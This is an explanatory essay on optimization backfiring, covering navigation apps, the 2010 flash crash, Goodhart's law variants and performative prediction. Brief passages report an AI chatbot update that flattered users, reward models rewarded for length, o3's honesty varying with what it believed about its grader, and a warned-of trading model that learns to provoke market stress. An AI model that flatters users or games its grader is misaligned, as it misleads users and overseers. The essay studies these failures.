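Chan, Kuncheria and Macfarlane (2022), in *Simulating the Impact of Dynamic Rerouting on Metropolitan-Scale Traffic Systems*, provide some of the strongest evidence that apps spread traffic in ways that reduce delay. They simulated a day of 19 million trips in the San Francisco Bay Area and varied the share of trips that could change route in response to traffic. Total delay kept falling as that share rose to 100%, although the gains shrank after 70%. When every trip could reroute, only 2% did. Those trips took 35 minutes on average, compared with 51 without rerouting, and covered no more distance.

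Most local roads absorbed the extra traffic easily. About 7,000 kilometres of them received more cars, but three quarters of that length had fewer than six extra vehicles in the whole morning peak. The rerouting created new congestion on 110 kilometres. The harm to residents was therefore concentrated, and a regional average would hide it.

The time savings are probably overestimated, because simulated drivers without rerouting took the route that would be fastest on empty roads, while real commuters know where the jams usually are. Chan and colleagues found that a 60% share of drivers with rerouting matched actual traffic best, which suggests that the Bay Area already has most of the benefit.

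Apps can concentrate traffic instead of spreading it out. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) simulated several services in Florence, Milan and Rome, and wider use concentrated the recommended routes on fewer roads in every case. The services still reduced carbon dioxide emissions when traffic was light. The contrast with the Bay Area may come from different assumptions about how people drive without an app.

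### Routing for the network and for lower emissions

An app could instead account for how each trip affects other drivers. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes Google's test of a mild version of this approach in ten large American cities. The researchers chose about 100 regularly congested road segments in each city. On some days Google Maps worked as usual, and on others it steered drivers away from those segments if a similar route took about as long. The trial lasted six months and changed the recommendations for fewer than 2% of observed trips.

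Speeds on the targeted segments rose by about 2%, and fuel consumption rates there fell by 0.5% to 1%. Across all the affected roads, including those that received the diverted cars, speeds rose by about 0.35%, or 0.5% at the busiest times. On a 30-minute drive made entirely on such roads, a 0.35% increase saves about six seconds. Drivers with and without the app benefited, and the gain came from changing very few trips.

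The design was well suited to the question because, unlike the social media experiments on scattered individuals, it changed the algorithm for a whole city at once, so the comparison includes the effect on other drivers. However, switching back and forth between days can't show slower responses, such as people driving more because the roads are clearer. The published results cover speed and fuel, but not noise or safety on the roads that received more cars.

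Google Maps also offers routes that use less fuel. In September 2025, this feature helped 45 million users in Brazil and saved an estimated 2.1 million litres of fuel, according to ESG News' *Google Expands AI Mobility Tools Across Brazil, Cutting Fuel Use and Emissions*. That is less than 50 millilitres per user. ESG News' *Google Maps Expands Sustainable Travel Features Across Europe* reports an estimated 2.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide avoided in 2024.

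Fuel-efficient routing optimizes fuel use for each driver separately. *Real-time marginal cost estimation for eco-routing navigation guidance*, from the University of Minnesota Center for Transportation Studies, points out that Google minimizes each driver's emissions rather than total emissions. If many drivers choose the same efficient road, the resulting congestion raises emissions per mile for everyone on it. However, the evidence so far is fairly favourable. *The Evolution of Eco-routing under Population Growth* (2026) cites simulations by Ahn and Rakha (2013) in which such routing reduced fuel use across the network in most cases, and did so further as more drivers took part.

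## The selling program in the flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5% to 6% in under five minutes and regained most of the loss within about 15 minutes, with no news to explain either movement. This became known as the flash crash. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US futures trading, investigated and concluded that an automated selling program had triggered it. The program set its pace by trading volume, which its own sales helped to raise.

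The program belonged to a mutual fund company, which the press later identified as Waddell & Reed. Bad news from Europe had pushed prices down all day, and the company wanted to protect a large portfolio of shares against further falls. It chose to sell 75,000 E-mini futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of these contracts follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies, so a seller gains when the index falls, which offsets losses on shares. A seller of that size normally wants to avoid driving down the price before the sale is complete, since each 1% off the average price would cost $41 million.

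### Volume as a measure of liquidity

A market is liquid if people can sell a lot without moving the price much. Liquidity is hard to measure because it depends partly on orders that buyers have not yet placed. Volume, the number of contracts traded, is easy to count, and on ordinary days a market with high volume usually has many willing buyers.

The company set its program to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume. If 20,000 contracts had just traded, the target for the next minute would be 1,800, and the program would sell more slowly if trading slowed. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where E-minis trade, defended the method as legitimate and consistent with market practice because it adapted to liquidity and split the sale into small orders.

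The program did not factor in price or time. According to the regulators' report, the same company had once sold a similar number of contracts using a mix of manual trading and programs that factored in price, time and volume, and the first 75,000 had taken more than five hours to sell. On 6 May the whole sale took about 20 minutes.

### From 2:32 to 3:08

The regulators published their final report on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *STAFF REPORT ON MAY 6, 2010 MARKET EVENTS*. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes the final report's account at length. The table follows that account, except for the time the sale ended, which comes from FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*. All times are Eastern.

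| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | The program starts selling |
| 2:32–2:45 | It sells about 35,000 contracts as the price falls |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 buy orders remain, under 1% of the number at the start of the day, and the exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon begins to recover |
| 2:51 | The program finishes |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its earlier price |

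Some of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within seconds and avoid holding much for long. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 such accounts. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not absorb a sale of 75,000. After buying some of the first contracts the program sold, they began to sell too, often to one another. In 14 seconds just before the pause, the report found, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

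Each time a contract changed hands it counted towards volume, although no new investor had agreed to keep it. The program therefore sold faster, which gave the fast traders more contracts to pass around. In *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, Kyle calls this a "hot potato" effect and concludes that it sped up the sale and probably made the temporary fall in price larger. By 2:45 volume was very high but hardly any buyers were left, so volume no longer indicated demand at all.

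### A simplified model of the loop

A small model shows how strong such a loop can be. It is a simplification and leaves out prices altogether. Let V be the volume in one minute and B the background volume, meaning all trading that has nothing to do with the program. Suppose that fast traders resell each contract from the program k times within a minute. Then

next minute's volume = B + 0.09(1 + k) × V

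If nobody resells (k = 0), volume settles at 1.1B. With k = 5, each contract the program sells adds six contracts to volume, the multiplier is 0.54, and volume settles at B/(1 − 0.54), or about 2.2B. The program then sells twice as fast as it would without reselling, even though no additional investor wants to buy. Once k exceeds about 10.1, the multiplier is above 1 and volume keeps growing until the program runs out of contracts.

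The last column below assumes a background volume of 6,000 contracts a minute, which is close to the average for the three days before the crash.

| Resales per contract (k) | Multiplier | Volume settles at | Time to sell 75,000 contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 1.1B | 126 minutes |
| 5 | 0.54 | 2.2B | 65 minutes |
| 9 | 0.90 | 10B | 22 minutes |
| 12 | 1.17 | Never settles | 12 minutes |

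The third row comes close to the real 20 minutes, but fast traders may have resold each contract fewer than nine times. Volume on 6 May was more than double the average of the previous three days, and much of the increase came from nervous investors who would have traded anyway. The more background volume there was, the less reselling it would have taken to finish the sale in 20 minutes.

This loop reinforces itself, whereas delayed travel times make drivers swing back and forth between two roads. It also needs no learning or search, since the program followed one fixed rule throughout. The rule worked badly because other traders' responses changed what trading volume indicated.

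### The five-second pause

The exchange had a safeguard called Stop Logic, which pauses trading when a chain of automatic sell orders is about to push the price too far. For the E-mini, the limit was six index points, or roughly half a percent. During the pause, traders can place, change or cancel orders, but no trades take place. The market then reopens with an auction, as it does each morning.

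CME Group credits the pause with giving buyers time to return. The timing fits, and the program can't have caused the recovery by stopping, because it sold its remaining 40,000 contracts after the pause. But Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in a separate paper also titled *The Flash Crash*, suggest another possible cause. They found that a public data feed had been reporting trades in a large S&P 500 fund with a growing delay since the crash began. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed began to label these trades as late, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. The labels may have brought back traders who had withdrawn because they distrusted the data. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary, and add that the pause may have been necessary for the labelling to catch up.

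The pause applied only to the E-mini. In the following minutes, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 individual shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, then returned to $39.51 at 2:50. Trades at one cent were possible because some trading firms had entered buy orders at that price purely as placeholders, and for a moment no higher buy orders remained.

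### The exchange's objections

CME Group disputed the program's importance the day after the report came out. The 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume. In the last three and a half minutes before the pause, when the price fell fastest, the program accounted for less than 5% of sales. It also sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising.

The first two objections are weaker than they look because they measure the program against total volume, which was inflated by reselling among fast traders. The rule itself also partly explains a share below 9%, since if volume rises by 80% from one minute to the next, 9% of the old figure is only 5% of the new one. Net positions are more informative. Kirilenko and colleagues calculate that, between 2:32 and the pause, long-term sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. The program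 sold about 35,000 in the same period. Without it, the imbalance would have disappeared if everyone else had behaved exactly as they did, though that is unlikely.

The third objection is stronger. The program sold about 2,700 contracts a minute while the price fell and about 6,700 a minute while the price recovered. Fast selling was evidently not enough to cause a crash when buyers were present.

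It is also unclear how aggressively the program sold. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the program never placed orders that would execute immediately against waiting buyers. Kirilenko and colleagues cite contrary evidence that about half of the program's orders were market orders, which accept the best price available, and half were limit orders, which set a minimum price.

In *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023) estimated how far a sale of this size should move prices. Their model, calibrated on some 400,000 orders from an earlier period, predicts a fall of 0.61%, but the actual fall was 5.12%. They suggest that the unusual speed of the sale may explain some of the gap. That would support the regulators' emphasis on the volume rule, but the model does not account for how fragile the market already was that afternoon, which could also have contributed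 to the gap.

*The flash crash* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) offers suggestive evidence that a breakdown in arbitrage between markets was a further cause. Arbitrageurs normally buy futures when they are cheap and sell the equivalent shares elsewhere, which spreads a large sale over several markets. If that trade breaks down, the seller has to rely on buyers in one market. The paper also shows that such a crash can be extremely costly for the large seller, so the volume rule was probably worse for the fund itself than a slower sale like its earlier one would have been.

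CME Group (2015) later said that both it and the regulators had concluded that the futures market did not cause the crash. That is hard to reconcile with the regulators' report, which begins its account with a futures sale.

### Whether fast traders made it worse

Kirilenko and colleagues compared the behaviour of high-frequency traders during the crash with their behaviour on the three previous days. The second-by-second relationship between these traders' holdings and the price did not change significantly as prices fell, but it did for slower intermediaries, whom the paper calls market makers.

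This shows only that the fast traders did nothing new, though people often take it as clearing them of blame. On ordinary days, too, they tended to buy just before the price rose and sell just before it fell, and they kept their holdings small. When a very large seller arrived, the same habits led them to sell about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, and the price fell sharply again. The loop in the model above requires only that fast traders behave as usual.

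The paper doesn't independently confirm the regulators' account, because their report drew partly on an early version of it. The paper's data cover only completed trades, so they can't show which orders traders withdrew.

### The case against Navinder Sarao

In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with contributing to the crash. Sarao placed orders he intended to cancel, a technique called spoofing. Other traders and their programs treat the list of waiting orders as a sign of supply and demand, so large fake sell orders can push the price down.

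The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) reports that Sarao's program kept four to six very large sell orders a few steps above the best asking price and moved them whenever the price moved, so that they almost never executed. On 6 May 2010 it changed its orders more than 81,000 times. The orders were worth $170 million to over $200 million and made up 20% to 29% of all waiting sell orders. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud and admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance in the market, and a court ordered him to pay more than $38 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that a judge sentenced him in January 2020 to a year of home detention, after what prosecutors called "extraordinary cooperation".

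Sarao's guilty plea establishes that he manipulated prices, but not that this caused the crash. His program cancelled its orders at 2:40, about two minutes before the steepest fall began. Aldrich and colleagues examined every change to the visible orders and found little or no relationship between later price movements and imbalances in buy and sell orders as far from the current price as his. They judge it "highly unlikely" that Sarao caused the crash, and find the regulators' original explanation consistent with the data. They can't rule out that some trading programs monitored such imbalances and withdrew from the market because of them.

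### Price bands and market-wide pauses

CME Group had called for uniform price limits, short pauses in all markets and an end to penny placeholder orders, and US regulators adopted versions of all three. The SEC banned the placeholders in late 2010. Since 2013, exchanges have also used price bands, which forbid trades too far from a share's average price over the previous five minutes. For the largest companies, the limit is usually 5% in either direction. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. Under this rule, Accenture could not have fallen to one cent within three minutes.

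Trading across the whole market now stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, for another 15 minutes at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. A fall as deep as the one on 6 May would trigger the first pause.

Critics worry that trading pauses have a "magnet effect". A trader who expects a pause has a reason to sell before it starts, and those sales push prices closer to the limit, which is another reinforcing loop. China provided a striking example in January 2016, when it introduced a 15-minute pause at a 5% fall and a full closure at 7%. On two days in the first week, prices hit the first limit and then reached the second within minutes of reopening. The authorities suspended the system after four trading days. Chinese shares were also under pressure for other reasons, so the episode doesn't isolate the magnet effect, but the limits were so close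 together that anyone who still wanted to sell after the first pause had good reason to sell quickly.

The American experience has been better. The market-wide pause took effect on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and on none of them did the market fall quickly to the second limit. A working group of exchanges and other firms later concluded that the pauses had calmed trading without causing harm, although the exchanges were judging their own rules. Bands on individual shares faced a harder test on 24 August 2015, when they triggered nearly 1,300 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Arbitrageurs had trouble pricing funds while some of the shares those funds held were not trading. Pausing shares separately can therefore interrupt trading between markets, and Menkveld and Yueshen blame a breakdown in such trading for part of the 2010 crash.

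In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the British financial system, warned that firms relying on similar AI models might take similar positions and sell at the same time. It also said that a trading model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make stress more likely. The 2010 program could not learn this. A trading pause gives people time to notice a program that is selling too fast, but it would be less useful against one that had learned to profit from pauses.

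## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The selling program of 2010 followed one fixed rule and caused harm within minutes, while crime prediction software learns from new records every day and may take years to go wrong. Both used an easily counted number as a substitute for a goal that is hard to measure, and in both cases the environment reacted to what the software did. The tables below compare all six cases. Researchers still disagree about much of the evidence, so the entries give the most likely interpretation.

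| Case | Measure | Goal | What responded | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media feeds | Predicted engagement | Closer relationships and well-being | Users, publishers and political parties | Weeks to months |
| Chatbots | Users' ratings, actual or predicted | Helpful answers | The model in training, then its users | Days to weeks |
| Police patrols | Share of recorded crime in the predicted squares | Less crime, fair treatment | Crime records, and crime itself | Months to years |
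| Medical scores | Accuracy, five-year survival or cost | Better health | Treatment, and the records it leaves | Hours to years |
| Navigation apps | Each driver's travel time | Short trips for all, quiet streets | Traffic | Minutes to years |
| Selling program | Trading volume | A good average price | Other trading programs | Minutes |

| Case | Who bore the harm | Did the operator's own goal suffer? | After switching off | What limited the harm |
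|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media feeds | Users and public debate | Business goals no, well-being unclear | On X, attitudes did not shift back within seven weeks | Less weight on predicted reshares for some topics |
| Chatbots | Users, and people they had fallen out with | Yes, by OpenAI's own account | The old version was back in about a day | Withdrawal of the update |
| Police patrols | Residents of over-patrolled or neglected districts | Unclear | Untested, but skewed records remain | Crimes that residents report |
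| Medical scores | Patients ranked too low | Mixed, as deaths on the liver waiting list fell | New rules can apply at once, but lost health does not return | Reviews and new estimates |
| Navigation apps | Residents of shortcut streets | Mostly not | Traffic can leave quickly | Congestion on the shortcut itself |
| Selling program | The fund, and others who sold near the bottom | Probably | Prices recovered while it was still selling | A five-second trading pause |

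Only the chatbot update and the selling program clearly or probably harmed the operator's own goal. In the other cases, most of the harm fell on people whose interests the measure left out. OpenAI withdrew its chatbot update within days, while Facebook weighed proposed fixes against their effect on its metric. Self-interest may explain the difference, since a company has an obvious reason to fix a fault that spoils its own product, but the chatbot's flattery was also unusually easy to see.

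Harm lasts longer when something stores the algorithm's effects. Traffic and prices adjust soon after a change, but a list of followed accounts or a police database retains the earlier effects, and switching off the algorithm only stops it from adding to them.

In all six cases, the measure left out something that mattered and gave no warning of the harm. The cases did not all involve hard optimization, since the selling program did not search for anything. Feedback wasn't always involved either, since the American algorithm that predicted cost instead of need was wrong from its first prediction. No one has measured the tail of the discrepancy in any of the cases, so they neither support nor refute El-Mhamdi and Hoang's theorems about tails.

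### How the cases came to light

Each of these six algorithms attracted attention because someone suspected harm, and each left enough evidence to examine, such as internal documents, randomized trials or a regulator's investigation. They are therefore not a random sample of the algorithms in use. The cases also differ in what responded to the algorithm, but that variety is a result of how they were chosen.

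A selection like this can show that optimization sometimes backfires and how, but not how often. Suppose companies and public bodies run 100,000 algorithms of this kind. If one in 1,000 does serious harm, there are 100 bad cases, and if one in ten does, there are 10,000. Either number is large enough to supply six striking examples.

The true rate of harmful side effects could be lower or higher than the cases suggest. Algorithms that work well attract few investigations, and most trading days pass without a flash crash. But harms that build up slowly or affect people with little influence may never be investigated, and companies often hold the data that would reveal them.

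Estimating the rate would require listing algorithms before knowing how they turned out, then following all of them. Gui and colleagues did something similar when they checked language models' answers to a range of questions and found few failures, but they used test questions rather than algorithms in public use. Patterns within the six cases call for the same caution. The two cases that hurt the operator were also among the fastest, but with so few cases that may be a coincidence.

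### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, sort failures by how the link between measure and goal breaks down:

| Variant | Why the measure fails | Example | Closest match among the cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting high scores also selects lucky errors | Picking basketball players by height alone | Reward models that mispredict ratings |
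| Extremal | Selection reaches values where the old relationship no longer holds | Wind gauges that read too low in winds beyond their design limit | Trading volume in the flash crash |
| Causal | The operator's own action changes the relationship | Building so many windmills that they alter the wind | Patrols that generate crime records |
| Adversarial | Someone with other aims acts on the measure | Breeding cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones | Parties that wrote harsher posts to suit Facebook's ranking |

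The basketball example comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019). The cobra story is set in colonial India and may be a legend.

The variants call for different responses. *Embedded Agency* describes the regressional variant as the easiest to beat, since anyone who knows roughly how noisy a measure is can discount high scores in advance. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model of this variant, the errors follow a bell curve, so the results are disappointing but not harmful.

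Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply once optimization goes far enough. Sometimes the measure was an approximation that held only in the ordinary range. In other cases, the world works differently beyond some point. The flash crash seems to be the second kind, because high trading volume no longer meant many willing buyers.

A causal failure can happen even if the operator understands the original relationship perfectly. A teacher who drills pupils in test-taking raises their scores on two tests, and each score then predicts the other less well. A teacher who alters the grades changes only the measure. Extra police patrols can resemble altered grades, since they can raise the number of recorded crimes even when the number committed stays the same.

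### Where the sorting fails

Most of the cases fit more than one row of the table. The flash crash was causal as well as extremal, because the selling program's own sales raised the volume it was tracking. If Sarao's fake orders contributed, the crash was partly adversarial too. Manheim and Garrabrant expect such overlaps and explain that adversarial failures work through the other three mechanisms.

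The online essay *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the categories are of different kinds, since "adversarial" describes who acts while the others mostly describe statistics. It also argues that the regressional variant isn't Goodhart's law, because a measure that is only as imperfect as it was before hasn't stopped being a good measure. The second objection is fair when errors follow a bell curve, but weaker when they have a heavy tail.

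Some failures fit none of the variants well. Manheim and Garrabrant say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization makes the relationship between a measure and its goal collapse. The liver score's five-year limit can put the wrong patient first even when only two patients are compared, so this failure can occur without optimization pressure. The failure of the algorithm that predicted cost could count as regressional, because cost reflects access to care as well as illness. But calling the difference between cost and illness noise would hide that it worked against Black patients.

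Data may not show which variant is occurring. In an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better. This failure is causal, but in the paper's experiments it would look much like a regressional one. The paper also set aside adversarial failures because models were then too weak to manipulate their measure. In tests by Højmark and colleagues, the honesty of OpenAI's o3 depended on what it believed about its grader, which suggests that this assumption is no longer safe.

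### Several optimizers at once

Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, took up the part of the scheme that he and Garrabrant had left least developed. The paper lists five ways in which several optimizing systems can fail together:

- **Accidental steering:** their combined actions push the surroundings past a point that none would have reached alone.
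- **Coordination failure:** they get in each other's way although their goals are compatible.
- **Adversarial optimization:** one exploits the weaknesses of another's model.
- **Input spoofing and filtering:** one feeds another false data, or hides true data from it.
- **Goal co-option:** one takes control of a computer or scoring rule on which another depends.

This describes the flash crash better than the four variants do. The selling program and the fast traders steered the market by accident, since the loop needed both the program's volume rule and the traders' reselling. Sarao's orders were spoofing, and Manheim uses the same practice as an example of it. When drivers who all want a short trip crowd onto one road, the result is a coordination failure. None of the six cases clearly involves goal co-option.

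Manheim's simplest example of a runaway is a pair of programs that set prices on Amazon and raised the price of an unremarkable biology book to tens of millions of dollars. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one seller's program charges 1.3 times the other's price, and the other charges 0.99 times the first's. Each rule is harmless if the other seller's price is fixed, but together they multiply the price by 1.287 each cycle, so a $50 book passes $10 million after 49 cycles.

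Manheim's list omits harm to outsiders. He defines these failures by the damage that a system's behaviour does to its own results, but residents of a street used as a shortcut don't run any of the competing algorithms. He also leaves out the feedback loop in predictive policing, because it involves several optimizers only indirectly. In a reply to the online essay, he argued that all such failures are really single-system failures caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination.

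### Stable and optimal models

The theory of performative prediction studies what happens in the feedback loop when a developer keeps retraining. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the field to a 2020 paper by Juan Carlos Perdomo and others. It also notes that performative prediction is not just another name for Goodhart's law, since a recommended route can fill up without anyone manipulating anything.

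*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces the underlying question to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people's reactions to a forecast can make it wrong. In the 1950s, Herbert Simon and others proved that accurate forecasts that account for their own influence do exist, but did not show how to find them.

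Let θ stand for a model and D(θ) for the data that arise when it is in use. Risk(φ, D(θ)) is then the average error that a model φ would make on the data produced by θ. The theory defines two kinds of good model:

Stable: Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(φ, D(θ)) for every alternative φ

Optimal: Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(φ, D(φ)) for every alternative φ

The definitions differ only in which data the rivals are judged on. A stable model does at least as well as every rival on the data that the stable model produces. An optimal model does at least as well as each rival would on the data that rival would produce. To check for stability, a developer can retrain and see whether the model stays the same. Checking for optimality is much harder, because it requires knowing how the world would respond to every alternative.

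### When retraining settles

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives the example of a platform that predicts how long people will watch a video and displays the videos with high predictions more prominently. Suppose that when it predicts θ minutes, people watch for 1 + bθ minutes on average. The 1 reflects the video's quality, and b is the strength of the prediction's influence. If the platform retrains on the latest data, each new prediction equals the average viewing time that the last one produced:

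next θ = 1 + bθ

Starting from a prediction of 0, this gives:

| Retraining round | b = 0.5 | b = 1.2 | b = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 2.20 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.64 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 7.44 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 25.96 | 0.67 |

For b = 0.5, predictions settle at 1/(1 − b) = 2, and people do watch for two minutes. For b = 1.2, predictions grow without limit. When b is negative, a higher prediction lowers the outcome, as when drivers crowd onto a road because an app predicted it would be fast. The predictions then alternate between too high and too low, and these swings die out only if b is above −1.

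In general, retraining converges if εβ/γ is below 1. Here ε is how far the data shift when the model changes by one unit, β is how strongly a shift in the data changes the slope of the error, and γ is how sharply the error curves upwards around its lowest point. In the video example, the error is the squared difference between prediction and outcome, which makes β and γ equal, so retraining converges if b is between −1 and 1. The simplified model of the flash crash has the same form, with its multiplier in place of b.

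You can't tell from the sign of b whether the influence is harmful. The sepsis warning made its own prediction less accurate by helping patients, while drivers who crowd onto a recommended road slow each other down.

Hardt shows that a penalty on large predictions can stop a runaway. With a penalty δ, the rule becomes

next θ = (1 + bθ)/(1 + δ)

and for positive b it converges whenever δ exceeds b − 1. At b = 1.2 and δ = 0.5, predictions settle at 3.33 minutes, although people then watch for 5. The forecast stays too low, but if b is the same for every video, predictions remain proportional to quality and the platform still ranks the videos correctly.

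That reassurance no longer holds if some videos benefit more from promotion than others. Under Hardt's formulas, a video of quality 1 with b = 1.2 still settles at 3.33, while a better one of quality 1.5 with b = 0.5 settles at 1.5. The platform ranks the worse video first, and further retraining never corrects the order.

### Why common learning methods tend to settle

The condition for convergence often fails in practice. Doctors may treat everyone whose risk score is above a cut-off, so a tiny change in the score can cause a jump in the outcome. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts more than ½, and 1 otherwise. A developer who retrains on the latest data will alternate between predicting 0 and 1 forever, and no single stable model exists.

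*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids this problem by letting the developer choose at random among all the models used so far. Its result is the best argument against expecting runaway loops everywhere. In the example, a developer who trains on the whole history of outcomes gets predictions that approach ½, and the mixture of past models becomes stable.

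The general result is based on regret, which is how much more error a learning method has made so far than the best single model would have made on the same data. If average regret shrinks towards zero, the mixture of past models approaches stability. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a model by small adjustments, makes average regret shrink this way for many common types of error. The result holds however people respond to predictions. It also holds when rival companies, such as those behind competing navigation apps, have models that affect the same surroundings, and when the effects of earlier models persist.

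The theorem requires errors to have an upper limit, and the guarantee for gradient descent also requires a limited range of models. The runaway at b = 1.2 meets neither condition. If the platform caps its predictions at 10 minutes, retraining raises the prediction to 10, where it stays even though people watch for 13. No permitted prediction fits those data better, so the result counts as stable even though the loop has pushed the prediction as high as the cap allows.

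Reaching stability may also take many versions of a model, and a large platform might release only a few dozen a year. A second paper by Farina and Perdomo, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), reduces the number needed to roughly d × log(1/ε), where d is the count of adjustable numbers in the model and ε is now the acceptable shortfall from perfect stability. For 20 adjustable numbers and a shortfall of 0.01, that is about 90 versions, ignoring constant factors. The paper also proves that, in the worst case, no method can do much better when the shortfall must be this small.

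### Why a stable model can still do harm

A stable model needs no further retraining, but it may still be a bad one. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic prove in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) that the only stable model can be the worst one available, even when retraining is sure to converge.

Their construction is abstract, but a bus company can illustrate it. Let the company choose a level of service θ between 0 and 4, and let better service attract more passengers, so that demand z is 0.75θ. The net benefit is θz − θ²/2. If the company takes last year's demand as given, its best choice is θ = z, so it cuts service by a quarter every year:

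| Year | Service | Demand | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 1.69 | 1.27 |
| In the long run | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each decision fits the latest data perfectly. The company ends with no buses and no passengers, which is a stable outcome, but the optimal choice was to keep service at 4. Farina and Perdomo acknowledge such cases and consider the question of when stable and optimal models coincide important and still open.

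Even an optimal model can be harmful if the error it minimizes doesn't account for the goal. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can always find accurate predictions efficiently, however much they influence outcomes, but that these predictions may be undesirable. Suppose a school's forecasts are self-fulfilling. If it gives every student a 100% chance of graduating, all of them graduate. If it gives them 50%, half do, and if it gives them 0%, none do. All three forecasts match the results. The 50% forecast has the largest prediction error because it doesn't identify which students will graduate, but the other two both have zero error.

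*Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (2024) finds the same conflict in networks of people who respond to predictions about one another. When the predictions have enough influence, several different predictions can each turn out to be accurate, but people are better off under some than under others.

In some of the cases, predictions are accurate even though outcomes are worse. In the Braess example, an app correctly predicts 80 minutes for the new route, although every trip was faster before the link opened. The retrained ECMO model is also accurate about the patients who are excluded from treatment because of its predictions.

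One response is to score a model by the outcomes it brings about as well as by its accuracy. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) notes that the framework allows this because the error formula can also reward favourable results. The school's formula could count graduates, for instance. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reports Khosrowi's objection that letting values shape predictions may make them less credible. Khosrowi also warns that merely cancelling out a prediction's influence may forgo real benefits. The developer would also have to write the goal into the formula, and people use a measure in the first place because that is difficult to do.

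## The argument for resilient algorithms

If nobody can write the whole goal into a formula, designers can at least limit the damage an algorithm does when its formula turns out to be wrong. A resilient algorithm keeps harm limited, and recovers, when its surroundings behave in ways the designers did not model. The case for preferring such an algorithm to the highest-scoring one goes like this:

1. Nobody can fully model how people, markets and other programs will respond to an algorithm in use.
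2. The design that scores highest on an imperfect model tends to owe more of its score to the model's errors than other designs do.
3. Designers should therefore give up some of the score in exchange for limits on the harm.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang reach this position from their work on tails and call for algorithms that are "resilient to counter-productive over-optimization". They warn that when there are feedback loops, the fact that a measure tracks the goal is only weak evidence that maximizing the measure is safe.

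As the COVID-19 pandemic began, Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, came to a similar conclusion. In *Efficiency vs. Resilience*, Vardi (2020) borrows the columnist William Galston's distinction between efficiency, which means adapting optimally to the existing environment, and resilience, which means being able to adapt when the environment is disrupted. Computer scientists have built fault-tolerant systems for decades, but Vardi thinks they still judge algorithms themselves almost entirely by the time and memory they use. His example is PageRank, Google's original method of ranking websites by the number and quality of links to them, which was so easy to manipulate that an industry grew up to do so.

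Vardi conflates two kinds of efficiency here. An algorithm can be efficient because it computes its answer quickly or because the answer scores highly. The argument for resilience concerns the second kind. PageRank's weakness, for example, had nothing to do with its speed, since a slower program that counted the same links would have been just as easy to manipulate.

*Limits of Optimization* (Carissimo and Korecki, 2023) gives the fullest defence of the claim that the response can't be modelled. Societies are open systems, so influences from outside any model affect them. For some processes, the only way to learn their state after a thousand steps is to run all thousand, so a designer who simulates one for a fixed period can't know what it would have done later. Optimizing can also change the thing being optimized. In one of the paper's examples, someone looking for the heaviest fish in an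 aquarium takes each one out to weigh it, and some react by overeating.

### The missing premise

The argument has a gap. When the goal and the discrepancy follow independent bell curves, error makes up the same share of every candidate's lead on average, however large the lead. Error therefore adds more points to the top score than to the others, but the top scorer is still the best choice, and choosing a lower-scoring candidate would be a waste.

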